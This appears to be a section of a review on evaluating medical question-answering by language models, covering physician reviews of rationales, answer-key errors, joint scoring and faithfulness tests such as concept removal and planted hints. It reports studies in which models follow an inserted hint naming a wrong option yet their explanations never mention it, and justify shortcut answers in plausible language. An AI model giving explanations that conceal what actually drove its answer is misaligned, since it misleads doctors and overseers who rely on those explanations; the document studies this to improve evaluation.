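GPT-4V answered 169 questions correctly (81.6%). The physicians found at least one flawed section in the rationales for 60 of those answers (35.5%). The other 109 correct answers had unflawed rationales, so GPT-4V got both the answer and the rationale right on about 53% of all questions.

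| Section of the rationale | Flawed, among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Image description | 27.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% |
| Recall of medical knowledge | 8.9% |

These figures add up to more than 35.5% because some rationales had flaws in several sections. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not recognize that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, had the same cause. In another, it chose the right answer without giving a sound reason for ruling out a similar disorder of the pupil.

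Most exam benchmarks with rationales have no images, so the knowledge and reasoning rows are a better guide to them. Between 12% and 21% of GPT-4V's correct answers had a flaw in knowledge or reasoning, depending on how much the two kinds of flaw overlap. That range may be too high for questions without images, because the reasoning section relied on the image description, and mistakes in the description could lead to mistakes in the reasoning.

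The flaw in the pupil case was an incomplete argument, not a false statement, so the 35.5% apparently includes sections that the physicians marked as only partially correct. The figure does not mean that a third of GPT-4V's correct answers came with dangerous explanations.

The rate also depends on which physicians judge the rationales. When Jin and colleagues had more physicians rate the 34 internal medicine cases, agreement (kappa) was 0.70 for reasoning, 0.56 for knowledge and 0.47 for image description, the section with the most flaws. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more of the questions correctly also found more flaws behind GPT-4V's correct answers (rank correlation 0.92). Jin and colleagues suggest that spotting a flawed rationale may take the same ability as answering the question. If so, the weaker reviewers missed some flaws and the true rate is higher. But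 with only one physician per specialty, the pattern could also come from differences between the specialties.

### How many doctors have to object?

A study in which three doctors read every explanation shows how much the choice of reviewer matters. *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) asked GPT-3.5 in Russian to explain why patients' complaints matched the diagnoses doctors had recorded. Three Russian-speaking doctors, with 9, 28 and 40 years of experience, then looked for errors. All three accepted the diagnosis itself in 388 cases.

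| Rule for calling an explanation faulty | Faulty explanations |
|---|---|
| At least two of the three doctors object | 20 (5%) |
| Any one of the three objects | 115 (30%) |

The three doctors objected to about 20%, 7% and 9% of the explanations. If they had objected independently at these rates, a majority would have objected to 3.5% of the explanations and at least one doctor to 32%. The actual results are close to these figures, so the doctors agreed about which explanations were faulty only slightly more than they would have by chance. The published counts also imply that all three objected to only three or four explanations.

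Many objections may have been arbitrary, or each doctor may have caught real errors that the others missed. Umerenkov and colleagues found some support for the second possibility, because objections by a single doctor were often valid. One of the researchers, who had medical training, also reread 40 explanations that at least two doctors had flagged and found invented symptoms in 24 of them. The doctors' comments mentioned invented symptoms in only 12. But the researcher knew what kinds of mistakes language models tend to make and that these explanations had already failed. Umerenkov and colleagues think the true rate is between 5% and 30%.

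The doctors were not fully consistent with themselves either. More than a month later, they judged newly written explanations for 131 of the same patients and diagnoses. Their verdicts on whether the explanations contained errors matched their earlier ones in 72%, 82% and 92% of cases. Some of the changes must be due to the new wording.

Explanations can also influence the people who judge them. All three doctors accepted the recorded diagnosis more often when they saw an explanation. One accepted it 95% of the time with an explanation and 86% without. A reviewer who judges an answer and its rationale together may therefore accept a doubtful answer because the rationale is convincing.

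GPT-3.5 explained diagnoses it had not chosen, so these rates do not measure how often a model wrongly explains its own correct answers. Its task was closer to that of GPT-4, which Qiu and colleagues used to write MMedBench's reference rationales. The Russian results suggest that more than a few of those rationales may contain false statements, although GPT-4 is a stronger model and was given different instructions.

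### A good explanation for an answer marked wrong

Reviewers sometimes approve a rationale when the decision doesn't match the answer key. In *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs*, Wornow, Lozano and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 read the records of patients with diabetes and decide which of 13 criteria for joining a clinical trial each patient met. Two clinicians then judged how accurately 486 of its rationales reflected the records.

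| GPT-4's decision, according to the key | Rationale correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| Wrong | 67% | 8% | 25% |

When GPT-4's decision was right, its rationale was faulty 3% of the time, or 11% if partially correct rationales count as faulty. Both rates are low compared with those in the image study, perhaps because GPT-4 could find most of what it needed in the record and did not have to recall it.

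The second row is more surprising, because two-thirds of the rationales for decisions marked wrong were fully correct. Wornow and colleagues suggest that either the answer key was wrong or clinicians could reasonably disagree about whether the patient qualified. The key was certainly disputable, since the two experts who labelled the patients agreed with a kappa of only 0.54. The criteria were also vague. When Wornow and colleagues rewrote them to match how the experts had applied them, GPT-4's score rose from 0.85 to 0.93 out of 1, which suggests that many of its earlier "errors" were disagreements about what a criterion meant.

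A less flattering explanation is that a rationale might have passed even if it drew the wrong conclusion from true facts, because the clinicians rated whether it matched the patient's record. To tell these explanations apart, clinicians would need to decide whether each patient qualified without seeing the key or GPT-4's decision.

Exam keys have similar problems. Strasser and colleagues reviewed 20 Swiss questions that GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 3.7 had answered incorrectly, and found three doubtful keyed answers. Because they reviewed only questions that a model had missed, they would not have noticed a doubtful key that both models matched.

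Some questions can't be answered properly even when the key is right. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) assembled 30 medical benchmarks and tested 61 models on them, and a practising physician examined samples from four of the benchmarks. One MedQA question describes a man with chest pain, an irregular pulse and low blood pressure, and asks for the next step in his care. It refers to an electrocardiogram that the dataset doesn't include. A model may still pick the keyed option, but if its rationale describes the electrocardiogram's findings, it has made them up. Warner and colleagues give examples of such questions but no overall rate.

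Faulty keys can also distort the joint score. If 5 keys out of 100 are wrong, a model that reasons perfectly will miss those 5 questions and get a joint score of 95%. A model that has memorized the keys could get 100% if its arguments for the 5 wrong answers convince the reviewers. Reviewers can prevent this only if they are free to reject the key, and rejecting it is harder when they have the official explanation in front of them.

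### Scoring the answer and explanation together

Medmarks includes MedExQA, a dataset that scores both the answer and the explanation. It has 940 questions from five medical specialties that other benchmarks tend to neglect. Experts wrote two reference explanations for each question, so a sound rationale that argues differently from one may still resemble the other. MedExQA is easy to confuse with *MedExpQA*, the benchmark based on Spanish doctors' explanations. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (2025), a survey, appears to mix them up when it credits work on MedExQA to Alonso and colleagues.

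The Medmarks code gives each answer a score of 0 or 100 and each explanation a score from 0 to 100. If the answer is wrong, the explanation automatically gets 0. The code then combines the two:

combined score = answer weight × answer score + explanation weight × explanation score

The weights add up to 1. The table below shows how this works for the tendon question with equal weights and invented explanation scores.

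| Response | Answer score | Explanation score | Combined score | Credit in the joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, with correct anatomy | 100 | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| E, with the tendons swapped | 100 | 20 | 60 | No |
| D, after correct anatomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The combined score differs from the joint score in the second row, where a right answer gets half the marks however bad the explanation is. This makes averages hard to interpret. With equal weights, a model with 90% accuracy and an average explanation score of 65 on its correct answers gets about 74, the same as a model with 80% accuracy and an average explanation score of 86.

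The result also depends on how the explanation is scored. The code can average several similarity scores, which may hardly penalize the swapped tendons. It can also use a model judge, as Warner and colleagues did for their open-ended tasks. One passage of their paper names GPT-5 nano as the judge for MedExQA, but another describes two judges, including GPT-5 mini, for all but two of the open-ended datasets. When they tried Gemini 3 Flash as a judge, it was far too lenient with numerical scores. A lenient judge would raise a model's combined score even if its explanations were no better.

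Warner and colleagues report one overall judge score per model for each open-ended dataset, so their results don't show how many correct answers had a sound explanation.

### Current models and other languages

These physician reviews all covered models from 2024 or earlier, so their rates may be too high for current ones. MedThink-Bench shows that a newer model's accuracy and reasoning can diverge, but its averages cover right and wrong answers together.

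Reviews in other languages don't show how often a right answer comes with a wrong explanation either. The doctors who checked Ferrazzi and colleagues' explanations in English, Italian and Spanish described the errors without giving rates. Gao and colleagues' physicians read explanations of correct answers in four languages but only chose the better of two, and both could have been sound or both unsound. Strasser and colleagues measured accuracy in German, French and Italian but reviewed explanations only for wrong answers, and entered those questions only in German.

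MMedBench, MedExpQA, HealMed and MultiMed-X do not report a joint score either. MMedBench's accuracy score comes from a separate prompt, so researchers would have to run the models again or grade the answer letter at the end of each rationale to compute a joint score.

A joint score would be most useful where accuracy can no longer separate the best models, as on the Japanese national exam. If two models both answered 96% of questions correctly, but 80% of one model's correct answers and 95% of the other's had sound explanations, their joint scores would be 77% and 91%.

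Measuring how often correct answers come with sound rationales would take a fair number of physicians. If about 10% of correct answers have a faulty rationale, estimating that rate to within three percentage points takes about 385 rationales per language, or about 2,300 for MMedBench's six languages. A clinician cost $9.17 per response in the Rwandan study. At that rate, reviewing each rationale once would cost about $21,000 per model. Three reviews would cost about $63,000, but they would let researchers publish both the share of rationales that most reviewers rejected and the share that at least one reviewer objected to.

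## Does the rationale show what the answer depended on?

A medically sound rationale can still be wrong about why the model chose its answer. To find out what the answer depended on, researchers have to change something and ask the model again. Medical rationales have scored poorly on tests of this kind, although some of the low scores are caused by how the tests are designed.

### Why reading the text is not enough

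As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, neither a reference rationale nor a reader's judgement can establish how a model arrived at its answer.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly, so for *FaithCoT-Bench* two experts on language models instead searched more than 1,000 reasoning traces, some on biomedical questions, for signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps. They labelled as unfaithful 185 (23%) of the 790 traces that accompanied correct answers. Their agreement was high (kappas of 0.81 to 0.97) after they discussed disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle.

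Agreement among raters shows that people can learn to spot the same signs in a rationale, but not that those signs reflect how the model reached its answer. The model may have used a step and left it out of the rationale, or chosen an answer first and then invented a complete argument for it.

### Four ways to test a rationale

| Test | Applied to the tendon question | Result expected if the rationale is faithful | What can mislead |
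|---|---|---|---|
| Change a fact | Let the boy bend the middle joint | The answer moves from E to D | The model may not know enough to answer the new question |
| Remove a cited finding | Delete the statement that he can't bend the middle joint | The answer changes or becomes less certain | Other clues may be enough |
| Delete or corrupt a reasoning step | In the trace, change "has cut both tendons" to "has cut only the deep tendon" | The answer moves from E to D | The model may correct the error without saying so |
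| Plant a hint | Add "the correct answer is B" | If the answer moves to B, the rationale mentions the hint | The software or judge may miss the mention |

In one of two 2023 papers that started much of this work, Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Accuracy fell by up to 36%, but the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

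Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning traces of Claude models by cutting them short, adding mistakes and paraphrasing them. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), how much the answer depended on the trace varied substantially between tasks.

Editing a step can change the answer only if the model writes the step first, as MMedBench's rationale prompt requires.

### What happens when a cited finding disappears?

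In September 2026, Bolla and colleagues tested six models, ranging from the 8-billion-parameter OpenBioLLM to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, on 150 English questions from MedQA. Each model explained its reasoning, listed the main clinical concepts behind its answer and chose an option. The researchers then removed the listed concepts from the question, one at a time, and asked again.

causal score = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / all cited concepts

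If a model cites five concepts and removing each one separately changes its answer in three cases, its score is 0.6. Overall, removing a cited concept changed the answer in 23.3% of cases, slightly below the 25% average of the six models' published scores. The score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues call the lower score for correct answers a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts, then justify them in plausible medical language.

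They also found that models with more consistent answers had lower scores (a correlation of −0.47). They take this as a warning that a consistent answer may come from a consistent shortcut.

### Redundant clues and unstable answers

A model can get a low score even if it used the concepts it cited. A rationale for the tendon question might mention where the knife went in as well as the two joints that the boy can't bend. E is still the best answer without the position of the cut, so a model that had used the position should still choose E when it is removed. If any two of three clues are enough for a diagnosis, removing them one at a time gives a score of zero even for a model that used all three. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues can distort the score, but in their worked example they still describe concepts as rationalizations if removing them made no difference.

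Chance works in the opposite direction, because an unstable answer may change no matter what the researchers remove. Bolla and colleagues also asked each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that lets a model's answers vary. OpenBioLLM gave something other than its usual answer in 27% of those runs. Any two runs of the same question must differ at least that often on average, because no answer is more common than the usual one. Chance alone could therefore account for OpenBioLLM's causal score of 28%.

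This assumes that the researchers used the same temperature after removing a concept. They give no temperature for those queries and describe no correction for chance. A temperature of zero would remove most of the random variation, but a model could still react to the change in wording. Their test with paraphrased questions shows how large that reaction can be. The table gives the share of answers that changed in each test.

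| Model | Cited concept removed | Question paraphrased | Question repeated unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-parameter version) | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% | 9% |

The last column shows the share of runs in which the model departed from its usual answer. For GLM-4.7, OpenBioLLM and MiniMax, removing a cited concept changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did. For the other three models, removing a cited concept changed the answer 9 to 19 percentage points more often than rewording did, which is better evidence that their answers depended on what they cited. This is a strict comparison, though, because the rewording changed the whole question, while removing a concept may delete only a few words.

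In the study's worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini's answer is a low level of parathyroid hormone. Two of the five concepts it cites, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, do not appear in the case as printed, so there was apparently nothing to remove. The study still counts both as causal because the answer changed. Excluding them would lower the score from three in five to one in three. GPT-4o-mini also changed its answer to this question after one of three paraphrases.

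Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show why such tests need a control. Across 919 MedQA cases, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they only reworded a sentence, a difference that could easily be chance. They recommend comparing every edit with a paraphrase that changes about as much text. When they reanalysed an earlier study of clinical models this way, only 5 of 120 tests found a significant effect. The method can still detect real effects, such as gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

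Redundancy and chance could also produce the correctness paradox without any shortcuts. Models tend to get a question right when several findings point to the same answer, so removing one makes little difference. They tend to be unsure of their wrong answers, so those change more easily. This fits the finding that scores were higher on harder questions and lower for consistent answers. Bolla and colleagues could use their repeated runs to estimate chance changes separately for right and wrong answers, which would show how much of the gap remains after accounting for chance.

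Bolla and colleagues also conclude that models can agree on an answer but reason differently. Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers, but on average only 8.8% of the concepts cited by either model were cited by both. However, the overlap between repeated runs of a single model was just as low, at about 7% on average, so the measure may mostly reflect how differently models phrase the same idea.

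### Measuring how far the answers shift

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, reduce the role of chance by asking every question 50 times. They also test all the concepts in a question, including those that the explanation leaves out. Their method for medical questions has four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in the question, such as the patient's age, symptoms and test results.
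2. It rewrites the question once for each concept, leaving that information out.
3. The model being tested answers the original and every rewritten version 50 times, with explanations.
4. GPT-4o records which concepts each explanation presents as reasons for the answer.

These records give two numbers for each concept, and their correlation is the faithfulness score:

causal effect = sum over the options of: new share × log(new share / old share)

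mention rate = explanations that present the concept as a reason / all explanations

faithfulness = correlation between causal effect and mention rate across the concepts

Suppose a model chooses E in 90% of runs and D in 10%. If removing a finding changes the shares to 80% and 20%, the causal effect is 0.04. If the shares become equal, it is 0.51. A test that looked only at the most common answer would miss the first shift. Fifty answers still give only a rough estimate, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information from similar concepts in different questions.

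On 30 MedQA cases, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 on how closely the concepts in their rationales matched the concepts that influenced their answers. All three tended to mention influential concepts more than unimportant ones, but the match was loose. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the scores don't establish which model is more faithful.

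The method can also show what an explanation omits, because it tests concepts that the explanation doesn't cite. In one question about the best long-term treatment, a 19-year-old woman with anorexia collapses at cheerleading practice. Claude's answers changed most when GPT-4o removed the statement that she was alert and oriented on arrival (an effect of 0.32). None of Claude's explanations gave this as a reason. Nearly all cited her vital signs and refusal of treatment, which had effects of only 0.07 and 0.10.

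For GPT-4o, the three published effects on the same question were between 0.02 and 0.04. A correlation doesn't depend on the size of the effects, so GPT-4o's score of 0.13 may reflect differences too small to matter.

The edits also introduced errors. GPT-4o deleted an ultrasound finding of a pelvic mass but left a question about "this adnexal mass". It removed the word "man" from another case but left "he". In a third, it listed chest pain, sweating and nausea as both the reason for the visit and the symptoms, although both referred to the same words in the question. Removing clues one at a time also does not solve the redundancy problem, and Matton and colleagues suggest removing several together in future work. The number of responses needed is another constraint, since testing one model on the 30 questions took about 17,000.

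### Hiding the quoted evidence

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. They describe their test as removing reasoning steps, but the models had to quote some words from the question in each step, and the researchers replaced those words in the question with a "redacted" label. The test is therefore more like removing a cited finding than like Lanham and colleagues' edits to the reasoning itself.

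About one redaction in ten changed the answer. Redundancy probably explains part of this low rate too. In the published example, a baby has light skin, silver hair, repeated infections and unusual white blood cells. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but "his bacterial infections" still appears in the next sentence as the reason for several hospital stays.

| Model | Questions right before redaction | Redactions that made a right answer wrong | Redactions that made a wrong answer right |
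|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 5% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 9% | 22% |

Removing steps lowered accuracy for all three models, from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT and by more for the others. Afolabi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it helped accuracy more often than it harmed it, because the last column has the higher percentages, and they treat this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. But the two percentages are shares of different totals. For every 100 questions, ChatGPT originally got 92 right and 8 wrong. Removing steps made about 4.6 of the right answers wrong (5%) and about 2.5 of the wrong answers right (31%).

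The gain on wrong answers may not come from the redactions either. A model that got a question wrong may get it right on a second attempt, even if the question hasn't changed. Afolabi and colleagues used the models' default settings and don't describe repeating the unedited questions, which would have shown how often this happens.

### Planting a hint

The same study's test with hints is more convincing because its effects are far too large to be chance. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line saying that a wrong option was correct, accuracy fell from 91% to 26% for ChatGPT, from 89% to 20% for Claude and from 87% to 13% for Gemini. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51 of 100 cases, and ChatGPT's and Gemini's never did.

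Physicians reading the explanations could easily miss this kind of influence. When five physicians rated the same three models' answers to patients' questions, they rated ChatGPT the most accurate. Those were different questions with no hints, but the comparison shows that a model can score well with physicians and still, on other questions, give explanations that omit what changed its answers.

The acknowledgement rates may be somewhat too low. The software searched for phrases containing the word "hint", so it would have missed an explanation that said "since B is given as the answer", although the researchers checked some of the results by hand and found no errors. The prompt also limited the reasoning to two to four sentences, which left little room to mention everything.

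Turpin and colleagues' older trick had almost no effect here. When B was the correct option in every example, the newer models wrongly chose B in at most 2% of cases. A model may therefore be affected by one kind of influence but not another.

Whether researchers detect an influence on the answer also depends on which text they read. Young planted six kinds of hint in 498 general-knowledge and science questions and tested 12 open-weight models. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces, compared with 28.6% of final responses. A rationale written for the reader can therefore omit an influence that appears in the trace, and a benchmark that stores only the rationale would lose that information.

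### Do the tests measure the same thing?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that failing to mention a hint may make an explanation incomplete instead of unfaithful. They tested three small models on general questions that take several steps to answer. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the traces failed to mention it. They then applied two other tests to those traces:

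- One replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been relying on the trace.
- The other trained the model to "unlearn" a single step. If the answer changed, the model had been relying on the knowledge in that step.

Many of the traces passed, including at least half of the Llama 3.2 3B traces that the researchers could put through the unlearning test. Gemma 3 4B did better on the first test and worse on the second, so even these two tests rank the models differently.

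Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for each question and measured how often at least one in a group mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this rate reached about 90% for Gemma in groups of 16. They take this as a sign that many explanations leave out the hint for lack of space. But a model with a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each explanation would also mention it at least once in about 89% of groups of 16. A patient or doctor usually sees one explanation, so the rate for a single explanation matters more to them. For hints hidden in formatting or computer code, generating more explanations made little difference.

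Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but say that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. They want a faithful explanation to include all the important causes of an answer and to contain steps that affect it. This standard is demanding but doesn't require a record of every internal computation. They estimate that 14 of 35 recent medical papers on step-by-step reasoning relied on the reasoning text as an account of how the model works.

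The two positions are compatible, because a trace can influence the answer and still omit what influenced the trace. Suppose a referral letter suggests a diagnosis and a model adopts it. The trace may have helped the model reach that diagnosis, so it could pass the three-dots test. A doctor who wants an independent opinion still needs to know that the model followed the letter, and only the hint test checks for that.

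Other comparisons confirm that the measures are not interchangeable:

- *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared a new measure with existing ones on one small model and found correlations of only about 0.10 to 0.30.
- *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied different classifiers to the same responses. By one, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, and by another 94.8%, because some classifiers look for a mention of the hint and others for a sign that the model relied on it.
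- *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve its results on others.

A benchmark should therefore name the test behind any faithfulness score and report more than one.

### How could researchers test several languages?

The few published faithfulness tests on medical questions appear to be limited to English. In their October 2026 review, Jiang and colleagues called faithfulness the weakest area of clinical evaluation. They found only one clinical study that tested it by removing evidence, although the studies by Matton and Bolla also qualify.

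Research outside medicine shows no simple pattern across languages. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) gave models maths problems, some of them unsolvable, and checked whether their explanations matched internal signs that they had recognized which ones were unsolvable. Gemma and Qwen models were more faithful in less represented languages than in English, while Llama 3.1 8B was most faithful in English and least faithful in Greek.

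*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) asked models to judge how two statements were related and to mark the words that mattered. When a Qwen model explained its answers to Bengali questions in English instead of Bengali, the words it marked matched people's choices better (0.51, up from 0.38). But for Hindi questions, removing the marked words disrupted the model's prediction less when it explained its answers in English (0.46) than in Hindi (0.72). Explanations in English may therefore look more convincing but be less faithful.

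A medical test could use the same questions in each language, as *HealMed* does. Physicians would first have to confirm that the correct answer is the same in every country involved. Bui and colleagues point out that MedExpQA kept the Spanish doctors' answers in all four languages without consulting physicians elsewhere. Bilingual physicians would then prepare and check several versions of each question:

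| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The original, repeated | Changes due to chance |
| A paraphrase that alters about as many words as the removals do | Changes due to chance and wording |
| One finding removed, with a separate version for each finding | Dependence on that finding |
| All the findings that support the same conclusion removed together | Dependence hidden by redundant clues |
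| A decisive fact changed so that another option is correct | Whether the answer moves to the predicted option |

The model would answer each version about 20 times and name the findings behind its choice. Researchers could then sort the removals into those the model had cited and those it had not. If the rationale is faithful, removing cited findings should change the answer more often than removing the others. For each language, they would calculate:

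excess change = changes after removing a cited finding − changes after a paraphrase

A model could look more faithful in the language it handles worse if the effect of paraphrasing were not subtracted. Suppose that removing a cited finding changes 25% of answers in English and 35% in Swahili, while a paraphrase changes 8% in English and 28% in Swahili. The model looks more faithful in Swahili on the removal figures alone, but subtracting the paraphrase figures leaves 17 points in English and 7 in Swahili.

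The researchers would also have to check which language the model used. In *CURE-Med* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro replied to Amharic and Yoruba questions in the language of the question only about 2% of the time. The researchers should count English explanations for Yoruba questions separately, since switching languages may itself affect faithfulness. If a model reasons in English and then writes its rationale in Thai, they should score both texts, because the rationale a Thai doctor reads may omit a finding that appears in the English reasoning.
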